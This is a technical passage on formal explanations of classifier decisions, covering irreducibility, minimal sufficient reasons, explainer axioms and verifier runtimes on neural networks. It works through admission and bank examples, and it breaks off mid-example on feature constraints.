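An explainer can satisfy success and non-triviality even if every explanation includes literals that make no difference to the class. Irreducibility rules this out by requiring that, for every explanation E ∈ L(x) and every literal l ∈ E, some instance y satisfies κ(y) ≠ κ(x) and E \ {l} ⊆ y. In other words, if we remove any one literal, the remaining literals also hold for some instance that the classifier puts in a different class, so they do not guarantee the class of x. For explanations of a class c, Amgoud and Ben-Naim use the same condition, except that y must be an instance outside c.

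Irreducibility requires a counterexample for every literal in E. If E is a sufficient reason, these counterexamples are all different, because an instance that contained both E \ {l} and E \ {l′}, for two different literals l and l′, would contain all of E and so would have the same class as x.

### Irreducible and minimal sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is minimal when no proper subset of it is sufficient. Irreducibility requires only that removing any single literal makes it insufficient, but for sufficient reasons the two conditions are equivalent.

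Every minimal sufficient reason is irreducible:

1. Let E be a minimal sufficient reason for κ(x), and let l be any literal in E. Since E \ {l} is smaller than E, it is not sufficient.
2. E \ {l} is still part of x. It can therefore fail to be sufficient only by fitting some instance y with κ(y) ≠ κ(x).
3. This y is the counterexample that irreducibility requires.

Conversely, every irreducible sufficient reason is minimal. The proof also uses monotonicity, which means that a sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add literals of x to it. This holds because the longer set fits only instances that the shorter one already fitted, and those all have the class κ(x).

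1. Suppose E is sufficient and irreducible but contains a smaller sufficient reason E′.
2. Choose a literal l that is in E but not in E′. Then E′ ⊆ E \ {l} ⊆ x.
3. By monotonicity, E \ {l} is sufficient.
4. By irreducibility, E \ {l} fits an instance of another class, so it is not sufficient. This is a contradiction.

The proof needs monotonicity because E′ may be several literals smaller than E, and irreducibility concerns only subsets that are one literal smaller. It would fail, for example, if "sufficient" were replaced with "has an odd number of literals", which is not a monotonic condition. The set {a, b, c} meets this condition, and removing any one literal leaves a set that does not. But {a}, a subset of {a, b, c}, also meets the condition. Some probabilistic guarantees are not monotonic either.

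Because of this equivalence, a program can show that a set of 20 literals known to be sufficient is minimal by checking only the 20 subsets that omit one literal, instead of all 1,048,575 smaller subsets. Marques-Silva (2024), in *An Overview of Symbolic Explainability*, uses the same shortcut for contrastive explanations, which are sets of features whose change can alter the class. Some papers on neural networks, such as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), define minimality directly by single removals.

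### The reasons for admission and denial

The college admits anyone who passed the exam and has at least one of F = 0, W = 1 or GPA = 1. The table below shows whether each of the five minimal sufficient reasons is irreducible. Each applicant is a tuple (E, F, W, GPA), so (1, 1, 0, 0) is someone who passed the exam, is entering for the first time, has no work experience and has a poor average.

| Reason | Literal removed | Counterexample |
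|---|---|---|
| Admit: {(E, 1), (F, 0)} | (E, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0), denied |
| | (F, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0), denied |
| Admit: {(E, 1), (W, 1)} | (E, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0), denied |
| | (W, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0), denied |
| Admit: {(E, 1), (GPA, 1)} | (E, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1), denied |
| | (GPA, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0), denied |
| Deny: {(E, 0)} | (E, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0), admitted |
| Deny: {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)} | (F, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0), admitted |
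| | (W, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0), admitted |
| | (GPA, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1), admitted |

There are no other minimal reasons. A set that guarantees admission must contain (E, 1), or it would fit someone who failed the exam. It must also contain (F, 0), (W, 1) or (GPA, 1), or it would fit the denied applicant (1, 1, 0, 0). It therefore contains one of the three reasons in the table. A set that guarantees denial but lacks (E, 0) also fits people who passed the exam, so it must contain (F, 1), (W, 0) and (GPA, 0) to rule out all three routes to admission.

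Amgoud and Ben-Naim remark that the reasons correspond to the rules' preconditions, and they extend this to "deny". This is only loosely true, because three of the five preconditions contain literals that can be removed.

| Rule | Precondition | Removable literals |
|---|---|---|
| 1, admit | {(E, 1), (F, 0)} | none |
| 2, admit | {(E, 1), (F, 1), (W, 1)} | (F, 1) |
| 3, admit | {(E, 1), (F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 1)} | (F, 1) and (W, 0) |
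| 4, deny | {(E, 1), (F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)} | (E, 1) |
| 5, deny | {(E, 0)} | none |

Each precondition contains exactly one minimal reason, so the two lists match one to one, but only the preconditions of rules 1 and 5 are themselves minimal reasons. If the explainer returned the preconditions unchanged, it would violate irreducibility. Amgoud and Ben-Naim correctly prove that their explainer for minimal reasons satisfies irreducibility, but the remark about the example is imprecise.

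The removable literals would mislead an applicant. Rule 4 would include passing the exam among the reasons for rejecting someone, and Rule 3 would include a lack of work experience among the reasons for admitting someone.

Explanations read off a decision tree can also include unnecessary features. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small tree that tests features 1, 2 and 4 to classify one instance. The values of features 1 and 4 alone guarantee that classification, so feature 2 can be removed from the explanation.

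### What irreducibility leaves open

Irreducibility alone does not make an explanation correct. Suppose an explainer gives {(GPA, 1)} as the explanation of "admit". Removing the only literal leaves the empty set, which fits applicants whom the college denies, so the explanation is irreducible. But it is not sufficient, because the college denies applicants with a good average who failed the exam. If the classifier assigns two classes, every explanation with a single literal is irreducible. Even {(E, 0)} is irreducible as an explanation of "admit", and so is the empty set.

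An explanation that does not guarantee the class is always irreducible. If E fits an instance of another class, then whatever remains after deleting part of E also fits that instance, so it does not guarantee the class either.

For the applicant (1, 0, 1, 0), whom the college admits, irreducibility excludes only four of the application's 16 subsets, those that are sufficient but not minimal. The ten that are not sufficient all pass, so irreducibility is useful only together with properties such as feasibility and validity.

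An irreducible explanation is not always the shortest one. The applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) is denied for two irreducible reasons, {(E, 0)} and {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)}, and the second is three times as long. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call an explanation "minimal" if no single feature can be removed, and "minimum" if no other explanation has fewer features. The difference in length has no upper limit. Suppose a classifier with n two-valued features assigns class 1 when f₁ = 1 or when all the other features equal 1. When every feature equals 1, one irreducible reason has a single literal and another has n − 1.

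Irreducibility also differs from relevance, which requires that changing each literal can take some instance out of the class. All three literals in {(E, 1), (F, 0), (W, 1)} are relevant to "admit", but the set is reducible because either (F, 0) or (W, 1) can be removed. {(F, 1)} is an irreducible explanation of "admit", as is any explanation with only one literal, but (F, 1) is not relevant because the college would still admit any admitted first-time entrant if F were 0.

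For sufficient reasons, irreducibility does imply relevance. Let E be an irreducible sufficient reason and l one of its literals. Since E is irreducible, some instance y of another class contains E \ {l}. This instance cannot contain l, because it would then contain E and have the class that E guarantees. If we change y's value for that one feature to the one in l, the new instance contains E and has that class. Changing this feature alone therefore changes the class, so l is relevant.

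### The order of deletion

The explanation that the deletion procedure returns can depend on the order in which it tries the literals. On the OR classifier, for the instance (1, 1), a program that tries f₁ first proceeds as follows:

1. Without (f₁, 1), the set {(f₂, 1)} remains. It fits (0, 1) and (1, 1), which both have class 1, so the program deletes (f₁, 1).
2. Without (f₂, 1), the empty set remains. It fits (0, 0), which has class 0, so the program keeps (f₂, 1).

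The result is {(f₂, 1)}. If the program tries f₂ first, the same steps with the features exchanged give {(f₁, 1)}.

The example also shows why the program has to delete literals one at a time. Each literal passes the test when the other is present, but deleting both would leave the empty set. Boumazouza and colleagues make the general point for neural networks that two features may be irrelevant individually but critical together.

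The order in which literals are tried makes no difference when a decision has only one minimal reason. Marques-Silva runs the procedure on an OR of four features for the instance (0, 0, 0, 1). It deletes the first three literals and keeps the fourth, and would do so in any order. But for (1, 1, 1, 1), only the last literal tried remains, so the 24 possible orders produce four different explanations, each from six orders.

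The order in which the program tries to delete literals determines which explanation it returns, and every minimal reason E results from some order. If the program tries the literals outside E first, it deletes all of them, because the remaining set always contains E and is therefore sufficient. It then keeps every literal of E, because E is minimal.

This choice can matter to the applicant. For the applicant (0, 1, 0, 0), the procedure returns {(F, 1), (W, 0), (GPA, 0)} if it tries removing the exam literal first, as 6 of the 24 orders do. The other 18 orders return {(E, 0)}. A college that always tried removing the exam literal first would never tell such applicants that failing the exam was enough for rejection. Both answers are correct and irreducible, so irreducibility gives no reason to prefer either.

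For images, the order affects both the length of the explanation and the running time. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) instead estimate importance by letting one feature vary at a time and computing a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the other classes. They try the features with the largest bounds first.

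### How hard the computation is

The instance itself is always a sufficient reason, but testing whether a smaller set is also sufficient is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample, which is easy to check, proves that the set is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that every instance containing the set has the right class.

Researchers often test sufficiency with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for an instance that contains the set and has a different class. If it proves that there is none, the set is sufficient. The deletion procedure runs this test once per literal, so it finds a minimal sufficient reason with n calls for n features. Checking whether a given set E is a minimal sufficient reason takes one call for sufficiency and one more for each literal in E.

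Cooper and Amgoud therefore classify finding one minimal reason as a problem that needs only polynomially many calls to a SAT solver, though a single call can still take exponential time. The result also applies only when the program has the classifier in an explicit form that it can translate into logic. Cooper and Amgoud write that a program that can only query the classifier as a black box has to search the whole feature space.

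Testing a set is much easier when the classifier is monotonic, meaning that changing a feature in a given direction never helps one applicant and harms another. The college's classifier is monotonic, so to test whether a set guarantees admission, we can therefore give every missing feature its least favourable value (E = 0, F = 1, W = 0 or GPA = 0) and run the classifier once. If the college admits this applicant, it admits everyone who fits the set.

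According to Marques-Silva, a program can find a minimal reason in polynomial time for several kinds of classifier, including monotonic classifiers, decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. Random forests and boosted trees are hard in theory, but existing programs handle them efficiently. Neural networks were also hard in practice until 2022, but he now describes them as having "some practical scalability".

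### Running times on neural networks

For neural networks, researchers use specialised verifiers in place of SAT solvers. They usually also let each free feature change by at most a small amount ε, rather than take any value. The explanation then guarantees the class only for inputs close to the original, and the counterexamples that show irreducibility must lie in the same neighbourhood.

VeriX, a standard program of this kind, makes one verification query per feature, according to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025). An image of 50 by 50 pixels requires 2,500 queries. A later version, VeriX+, uses fewer queries by testing features in batches.

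Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+ with their own program, FAME, on handwritten digits and traffic signs. FAME calculates a cautious upper limit on how much a group of pixels could shift the result. If a shift of that size could not change the class, FAME frees the whole group. It then recalculates the limits and tries again. Because the limits are cautious, FAME may keep pixels it could safely have freed, so its result is sufficient but possibly reducible. VeriX+ can then check the remaining pixels exactly. The table gives averages per explanation on an Apple M2 Pro computer.

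| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

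FAME's explanations were larger on the fully connected network for signs, although the paper says they are consistently smaller. On the convolutional network for signs, the exact check raised the average time from 7 to 138 seconds and removed no pixels, which confirmed that the explanations were already irreducible.

Larger networks take much longer. De Palma and colleagues tested networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 activation units on the digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes. They allowed the verifier 60 seconds per query. When it ran out of time on a feature, the standard method kept that feature in the explanation.

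| Network and images | Average time | Features kept | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 units, digits | 45 min | 248 | 0 |
| 25,000 units, photographs | 2.5 h | 461 | 0 |
| 230,000 units, digits | 4 h | 452 | 0 |
| 230,000 units, photographs | 7.1 h | 731 | 0 |

The samples are small, with ten images per row for the smaller network and three for the larger, but the zeros are still striking. The program kept all of these features because it ran out of time, without showing that any of them was needed. The explanations are sufficient within the neighbourhood, but it is unknown whether they are irreducible. De Palma and colleagues write that proving irreducibility is feasible for networks with about 20 to 60 units.

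When the verifier times out on a feature, their alternative puts that feature into a separate group U and lets the features in U vary in all later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find. The features for which the verifier finds a counterexample form a group C. For the smaller network and the digits, the average time fell from 45 to 10 minutes, and 160 of the 255 features kept were in C. For the larger network and the photographs, it fell from 7.1 to 1.8 hours, and 467 of the 733 features kept were in C.

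These counterexamples show that C alone is irreducible, because each one leaves the rest of C unchanged. The whole explanation, C and U together, is sufficient, but the counterexamples do not show that it is irreducible, because they also change features in U. The verifier could not determine whether C alone is sufficient. If it is, C is a minimal sufficient reason.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests of VeriX with the largest possible neighbourhood, ε at 100%, which presumably lets each feature take any value in its range. VeriX performed well on medical datasets, which usually have far fewer features than images, but it failed to compute explanations for most of the image tasks on networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer.

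### The argument from cognitive limits

Cooper and Amgoud justify minimal explanations by the "well known cognitive limitations" of the people who read them. The implied argument is that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, so an explainer should leave out any literal that adds nothing to the guarantee.

They cite one work in support and report no experiment with users. Boumazouza and colleagues likewise call a smaller explanation "strictly better" if it is still sufficient, but they measure only size and running time. Psychologists have good evidence that working memory is small, but this does not show that people understand a classifier better once a program has removed the idle literals. To test that, one could give some applicants {(E, 1), (W, 1)} and others the same explanation with (GPA, 0) added, then ask both groups to predict the college's other decisions.

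Even if the premise is right, it supports short explanations, and irreducible explanations can be very long. If a classifier assigns class 1 when an odd number of its two-valued features equal 1, the only sufficient reason for a decision is the entire instance. The explanations that VeriX+ checked in the FAME experiments averaged between 114 and 333 pixels, too many to keep in mind. An explanation with two literals is easy to remember even if one of them is redundant.

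A better argument is that idle literals mislead people who assume that every feature in an explanation mattered to the decision. The applicant rejected under rule 4 might conclude that passing the exam had counted against them. This argument does not depend on the limits of memory, so it applies to short explanations as well as long ones. Marques-Silva defends irreducibility by appealing to Occam's razor and calls features that appear in no minimal reason "absolutely unimportant".

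Removing literals can also hide useful information. If the applicant (1, 0, 1, 0) receives only {(E, 1), (F, 0)}, they do not learn that their work experience would have secured admission too. Adding (W, 1) to the explanation would include this experience but wrongly suggest that both conditions were necessary. The explainer can avoid both problems by returning the two minimal reasons separately.

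Showing every irreducible explanation is not always practical. Suppose a classifier has 15 two-valued features and assigns class 1 when at least eight of them equal 1. If all 15 equal 1, any eight of those feature values form a minimal sufficient reason, which gives 6,435 irreducible explanations of one decision. That is too many to read, so someone has to choose which to show, and irreducibility does not help with that choice.

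## How the three properties are proved, and whether they single out one function

Success, non-triviality and irreducibility are logically independent, so they can hold or fail in any combination. The table lists an explainer for each of the eight combinations and shows what it returns on the OR classifier for (1, 1), which has class 1, and for (0, 0), which has class 0. In the last two columns, x stands for the whole instance.

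| Success | Non-triviality | Irreducibility | What the explainer returns | For (1, 1) | For (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | every minimal sufficient reason | {{(f₁, 1)}, {(f₂, 1)}} | {x} |
| yes | yes | no | the whole instance | {x} | {x} |
| yes | no | yes | the empty set | {∅} | {∅} |
| yes | no | no | the empty set and the whole instance | {∅, x} | {∅, x} |
| no | yes | yes | nothing | ∅ | ∅ |
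| no | yes | no | every sufficient reason that is not minimal | {x} | ∅ |
| no | no | yes | the empty set, for class 1 only | {∅} | ∅ |
| no | no | no | the empty set and the whole instance, for class 1 only | {∅, x} | ∅ |

A "yes" must hold for every classifier that assigns at least two classes. Most of these entries follow directly from the definitions or from earlier proofs. The explainer that returns only non-minimal sufficient reasons needs a short argument. A non-minimal reason contains a smaller one, so it cannot be empty. It is reducible, because every irreducible sufficient reason is minimal. The explainer fails success at (0, 0) because the only sufficient reason there is the whole instance, which is minimal.

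Many different explainers satisfy all three properties. For a decision of class 1, the OR classifier has five non-empty irreducible candidates: the four single literals and {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)}. An explainer may return any non-empty selection of them, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers. For (0, 0), all eight non-empty partial assignments are irreducible, which gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255. Three instances have class 1, so there are 31³ × 255 = 7,596,705 ways to explain the classifier's four decisions. If we also require feasibility and validity, only three of these ways remain. They differ only at (1, 1), where the explainer can return {(f₁, 1)}, {(f₂, 1)} or both.

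### Proofs and counterexamples

Each property is a claim about every classifier and every instance, so testing an explainer on thousands of decisions cannot prove that it has the property, but one counterexample is enough to disprove it. Cooper and Amgoud use only the OR classifier's decision on (1, 1) to show that the explainer that returns all sufficient reasons violates irreducibility.

An explainer that violates a property on one classifier may satisfy it on others. For example, the same explainer never returns a reducible explanation on the classifier that assigns class 1 when exactly one of two features equals 1, because the only sufficient reason for each instance is the instance itself. A cross in a published table of properties therefore means that the explainer violates the property on at least one classifier, while a tick means that it satisfies the property on every classifier.

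### The inheritance rule

Many published proofs compare two explainers, one of which always returns a subset of what the other returns. Amgoud and Cooper write L ⊑ L′ when L(x) ⊆ L′(x) for every classifier and every instance x. If L ⊑ L′, then:

- If L′ satisfies non-triviality, so does L. Every explanation in L(x) is also in L′(x), so it is not empty.
- If L′ satisfies irreducibility, so does L. Whether an explanation is irreducible depends only on the explanation, the classifier and the class of x. It does not depend on what else the explainer returns.
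- If L satisfies success, so does L′. There is at least one explanation in L(x), and L′(x) contains it.

If the larger explainer L′ satisfies non-triviality or irreducibility, the smaller explainer L thus satisfies it too, because L′ returns every explanation that L returns, including any reducible ones. If L satisfies success, so does L′, because L returns nothing for any instance where L′ returns nothing.

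Cooper and Amgoud compare eleven kinds of explanation, but because of the rule, not every kind needs its own proof for each property. For example, they prove success for minimal sufficient reasons, and success for all sufficient reasons follows. When they find a reducible explanation of one kind, it also disproves irreducibility for every wider kind.

The rule extends to other properties. Feasibility, validity, relevance and coreness pass down because each is a condition on single explanations. Coherence, a condition on pairs of explanations, also passes down because removing explanations cannot create a conflicting pair. Representativity and exhaustivity pass up because both require certain explanations to be present.

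Some properties can be lost both when an explainer returns more explanations and when it returns fewer. Amgoud and Cooper define a property called equivalence, which requires all instances of the same class to receive the same explanations. An explainer that returns nothing satisfies it, and so does one that returns every partial assignment for every question. The explainer that returns the minimal sufficient reasons lies between these two but violates equivalence. On the OR classifier, it returns {(f₁, 1)} for (1, 0) and {(f₂, 1)} for (0, 1), although both instances have class 1.

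The rule also means that a representation theorem can single out a useful explainer only if one of its properties requires the explainer to return something, as success and representativity do. This is because an explainer that returns nothing satisfies every property that only restricts which explanations are returned. In Amgoud and Cooper's list of nine axioms for counterfactuals, for example, an explainer that returns nothing satisfies all except success.

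### All sufficient reasons, or only the minimal ones

Amgoud and Ben-Naim study two explainers for classes, which differ only in whether they require explanations to be minimal. The all-abductive explainer, aAbd, returns every partial assignment that guarantees the class. The min-abductive explainer, mAbd, returns only those with no proper subset that also guarantees the class, so mAbd ⊑ aAbd.

The difference in size is large even for the college admission classifier, which has 81 partial assignments. A partial assignment guarantees admission if it contains (E, 1) and at least one of (F, 0), (W, 1) and (GPA, 1). Of the 27 partial assignments that contain (E, 1), 8 contain none of the other three literals, which leaves 19 that guarantee admission. All 27 that contain (E, 0) guarantee denial, as do the two that lack (E, 0) but contain (F, 1), (W, 0) and (GPA, 0).

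| Class | Returned by aAbd | Returned by mAbd |
|---|---|---|
| admit | 19 | 3 |
| deny | 29 | 2 |

Anyone who has the output of mAbd can reconstruct the longer output of aAbd, because every sufficient reason is a minimal one with zero or more literals added.

Both explainers satisfy seven of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's ten properties: success, non-triviality, feasibility, representativity, exhaustivity, completeness and coherence. In their paper, completeness means that every core literal appears in some explanation. mAbd also satisfies irreducibility and relevance. Neither explainer satisfies coreness.

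aAbd violates both irreducibility and relevance because one of its explanations of "admit" is {(E, 1), (F, 0), (GPA, 0)}. Removing (GPA, 0) leaves a set that still guarantees admission. (GPA, 0) is also irrelevant to "admit", because replacing a poor average with a good one never causes a rejection. mAbd violates coreness because it returns {(E, 1), (F, 0)} although many admitted applicants have F = 1. By the inheritance rule, aAbd violates coreness too.

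### Why three properties force every reason to be sufficient

Amgoud and Ben-Naim show that feasibility, representativity and coherence together lead to sufficient reasons, although neither explainer is defined in terms of these properties. If a class explainer L has all three, every explanation it returns guarantees the class. The proof is the same as the earlier derivation of validity from success, feasibility and coherence, but with representativity in place of success. Suppose E ∈ L(c) also fitted an instance y of another class. By representativity, some explanation E′ of y's class would fit y too, but coherence forbids E and E′ from fitting the same instance. Success for classes would not be enough, because it guarantees only that y's class has some explanation, which may not fit y.

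Given representativity and coherence, feasibility is needed only to exclude contradictory reasons. Amgoud and Ben-Naim allow a reason to be any set of literals, including a contradictory one such as {(E, 0), (E, 1)}. No instance contains this set, so an explainer could add it to the reasons for "admit" without violating representativity or coherence. If an explainer can return only partial assignments, as elsewhere in this literature, feasibility follows from the other two properties, because a reason for class c then fits at least one instance, and by the argument above that instance has class c.

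Exhaustivity also follows. Suppose a literal l is relevant to c. Then some instance x of class c contains l, and changing that one feature turns x into an instance y of another class. By representativity, x contains an explanation E of c. If E did not include l, then y would also contain E and would have class c. So E includes l.

The converse of the main result also holds. An explainer satisfies representativity, feasibility and coherence if it returns only sufficient reasons and every instance of a class contains at least one of the reasons returned for that class. Representativity holds by definition. Feasibility holds because a sufficient reason for a class fits some instance, and that instance belongs to the class. Coherence holds because an instance that contained sufficient reasons for two classes would belong to both.

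Amgoud and Ben-Naim call the explainers in this family sufficiency class explainers. The family includes aAbd, mAbd and an explainer that lists all the instances of each class. They write that a sufficiency class explainer violates irreducibility and relevance, but mAbd satisfies both, so it would be more accurate to say that some members violate them. In their 2026 comparison of counterfactual explainers, Amgoud and Cooper use a separate symbol for properties that only some members of a family satisfy.

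### Testing the theorem about minimal reasons

Amgoud and Ben-Naim claim more, without printing a proof. Their representation theorem for minimal reasons states that a class explainer satisfies irreducibility, feasibility, representativity and coherence if and only if it is mAbd. They also describe mAbd as the only explainer that satisfies all their properties except coreness.

The theorem is correct that mAbd satisfies the four properties, but mAbd is not the only explainer that does. The following counterexample, which is new and unpublished, is small enough to check by hand.

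Suppose a bank considers three features, each with value 0 or 1: whether an applicant has a job (a), good references (b) and savings (c). It lends to people with a job if they have good references, and to people without a job if they have savings. In logical notation, it lends when (a and b) or (not a and c).

| Applicant (a, b, c) | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons that fit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | refuse | {(a, 0), (c, 0)} and {(b, 0), (c, 0)} |
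| (0, 0, 1) | lend | {(a, 0), (c, 1)} |
| (0, 1, 0) | refuse | {(a, 0), (c, 0)} |
| (0, 1, 1) | lend | {(a, 0), (c, 1)} and {(b, 1), (c, 1)} |
| (1, 0, 0) | refuse | {(a, 1), (b, 0)} and {(b, 0), (c, 0)} |
| (1, 0, 1) | refuse | {(a, 1), (b, 0)} |
| (1, 1, 0) | lend | {(a, 1), (b, 1)} |
| (1, 1, 1) | lend | {(a, 1), (b, 1)} and {(b, 1), (c, 1)} |

The class "lend" has three minimal sufficient reasons, two of which come directly from the bank's rule. The third, {(b, 1), (c, 1)}, is sufficient because someone with both references and savings gets the loan with or without a job. It is minimal because the bank refuses an applicant with only references, (0, 1, 0), and an applicant with a job and savings but no references, (1, 0, 1).

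Let G be the explainer that returns only {(a, 1), (b, 1)} and {(a, 0), (c, 1)} for "lend". For "refuse", and for every class of every other classifier, G returns the same as mAbd. G then satisfies all four properties:

- **Irreducibility, feasibility and coherence** hold because G ⊑ mAbd and all three pass down.
- **Representativity** holds for "lend" because (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) contain {(a, 1), (b, 1)}, while (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) contain {(a, 0), (c, 1)}. In every other case, G inherits it from mAbd by returning the same explanations.

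But G is not mAbd, because it omits {(b, 1), (c, 1)}. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore false as stated.

G also satisfies success, non-triviality and relevance. Exhaustivity follows from feasibility, representativity and coherence, and completeness follows from exhaustivity because every core literal is relevant. The longer list of properties therefore does not single out mAbd either, since G satisfies the same nine.

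Amgoud and Ben-Naim's formal definition allows an explainer to return any set of sets of literals, and none of the four properties requires it to return every reason of the kind it looks for. Such a requirement would exclude G, and one might defend the theorem by reading it into their description of a class explanation as "the complete set of reasons". No correction to the theorem seems to have been published.

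The admission example could not have exposed the error, because for each of its five minimal reasons, some applicant contains that reason and no other. For example, the applicant (1, 1, 1, 0), who passed the exam and has work experience but no other advantage, contains only one minimal reason, {(E, 1), (W, 1)}, so the explainer must return it to satisfy representativity. In the bank example, however, every applicant who contains {(b, 1), (c, 1)} also contains another minimal reason for "lend".

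### What the four properties do establish

The theorem becomes correct if it describes a family instead of a single function. A class explainer L satisfies irreducibility, feasibility, representativity and coherence if and only if, for every class c of every classifier:

- L returns only minimal sufficient reasons for c, and
- every instance of c contains at least one of the reasons returned.

To prove this, suppose first that L has the four properties. Feasibility, representativity and coherence together make every explanation sufficient, and an irreducible sufficient reason is minimal. The second condition is representativity. Conversely, if L meets both conditions, then L ⊑ mAbd, so L inherits irreducibility, feasibility and coherence from mAbd, and representativity holds by the second condition.

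So mAbd is the largest member of the family. It is the only possible output for a class if, for each minimal reason, there is an instance that fits that reason and no other minimal reason for the class. This is true of class 1 in the earlier classifier, which requires at least eight of 15 features to equal 1. An instance with exactly eight features equal to 1 contains only one minimal reason for class 1, so an explainer in this family must return all 6,435 minimal reasons to satisfy representativity.

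At the other extreme, two members of the family may have no explanation of a class in common. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 when three two-valued features a, b and c are not all equal. Class 1 has six instances and six minimal reasons, and each reason fits two instances. One explainer could return {(a, 0), (c, 1)}, {(b, 1), (c, 0)} and {(a, 1), (b, 0)}. Another could return the other three, {(a, 0), (b, 1)}, {(a, 1), (c, 0)} and {(b, 0), (c, 1)}. Each list covers all six instances, so both explainers can satisfy the four properties.

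We could single out mAbd by adding a property that requires every minimal sufficient reason to appear, but the resulting theorem would not be very interesting, because that property is nearly the definition of mAbd. Later papers mostly characterise families of functions instead. For explanations computed from samples, Amgoud and colleagues show that feasibility, validity and irreducibility together characterise the explainers that return only minimal reasons, though not necessarily all of them.

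For single decisions, success, feasibility, validity on the whole feature space and irreducibility also leave a choice of explainers. An explainer satisfies all four exactly when it returns one or more minimal sufficient reasons for every decision and nothing else. A decision with k minimal sufficient reasons therefore has 2ᵏ − 1 permitted answers.

The choice can matter to the person concerned. For example, a bank might approve a loan for an applicant with a job, good references and savings. If the bank uses G and keeps only the explanations that fit this applicant, it will cite the job and the references, and omit that the references and savings would have been enough without the job. The applicant could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that they would not have received the loan without a job.

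## Constraints between features: irreducible explanations can still be redundant

Most of the definitions so far treat every combination of feature values as possible, but constraints such as "only women can be pregnant" rule some combinations out. Other constraints come from how people encode data. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of twelve binary features, one for each month, where exactly one feature equals 1.

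Let P be the set of possible instances, meaning those that satisfy all the constraints. A set E ⊆ x is a sufficient reason for κ(x) if every instance in P that fits E has the class κ(x). Success and non-triviality likewise concern only decisions on possible instances, and the counterexamples that irreducibility requires must also be possible.

Constraints between features can shorten explanations because they rule out some counterexamples. Suppose the instance (1, 0) is impossible for the OR classifier. Explaining the decision on (0, 0) required both literals without this constraint, but {(f₂, 0)} is now sufficient because (0, 0) is the only possible instance with f₂ = 0. The explanation {(f₁, 0), (f₂, 0)} is therefore reducible. In general, every minimal sufficient reason computed without the constraints contains one computed with them.

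Gorji and Rubin also showed that programs written for the unconstrained case still work if impossible instances are treated as members of the class being explained, so that they never count as counterexamples. Treating them as members of the other class makes them count as counterexamples and gives the longest reasons.

Constraints can also create new explanations. Suppose (1, 0) is still impossible, but the classifier now assigns class 1 exactly when f₁ = 0. One explanation for the decision on (0, 0) is {(f₁, 0)}. Another is {(f₂, 0)}. The classifier ignores f₂, but f₂ = 0 is possible only when f₁ = 0, so f₂ = 0 also guarantees class 1. Both explanations are irreducible, but Cooper and Amgoud call the second one superfluous.

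### Coverage

Suppose a clinic's classifier selects patients for screening if they are women or pregnant. The decision on a pregnant woman has two irreducible explanations, {(woman, 1)} and {(pregnant, 1)}. The second is redundant because every pregnant patient is a woman, so the first already applies to her.

Cooper and Amgoud compare such explanations by their coverage, the set of possible instances an explanation fits:

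cov(E) = {y ∈ P : E ⊆ y}.

Here {(woman, 1)} covers two possible instances and {(pregnant, 1)} covers only one of them.

Without constraints between features, comparing partial assignments by coverage gives the same result as comparing them by subset. One covers strictly more instances than another exactly when it is a proper subset of the other. If E′ contains a literal that E lacks, some instance fits E but has a different value for that feature, so E′ does not cover it. With constraints, that instance may be impossible, so two sets with no literal in common can have nested coverage, as in the clinic example, or even the same coverage.

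Cooper and Amgoud define three kinds of coverage-based explanation:

- A **plain** coverage-based explanation is a sufficient reason E such that no other sufficient reason for the same decision has coverage strictly containing cov(E).
- A **minimal** one is a plain one with no smaller plain one inside it.
- The **preferred** ones are a selection from the minimal ones, with exactly one from each group that has the same coverage.

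When there are no constraints, all three are simply the minimal sufficient reasons.

### Success and irreducibility

Every decision on a possible instance x has a plain coverage-based explanation:

1. As before, x itself is a sufficient reason, and there are only finitely many sufficient reasons.
2. Start with any sufficient reason. If another has strictly larger coverage, move to that one, and repeat.
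3. Coverage grows at every move, so no sufficient reason comes up twice. The process must stop, and it stops at a reason whose coverage no other strictly contains.

Cooper and Amgoud's proof instead arranges all the sufficient reasons in a single chain, each with larger coverage than the last. Their argument does not justify this step, and sufficient reasons need not form a chain. On the OR classifier without constraints, {(f₁, 1)} and {(f₂, 1)} each cover an instance that the other does not. The theorem still holds because the proof above relies only on finiteness.

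Success also follows for the other two kinds. Among finitely many plain explanations, at least one contains no smaller one, so a minimal explanation exists. Choosing one from each group then leaves at least one preferred explanation.

The plain form can violate irreducibility. Cooper and Amgoud's counterexample has three two-valued features, A, B and C, with the constraint A = B, and a classifier that outputs the value of A.

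| Possible instance (A, B, C) | Class |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

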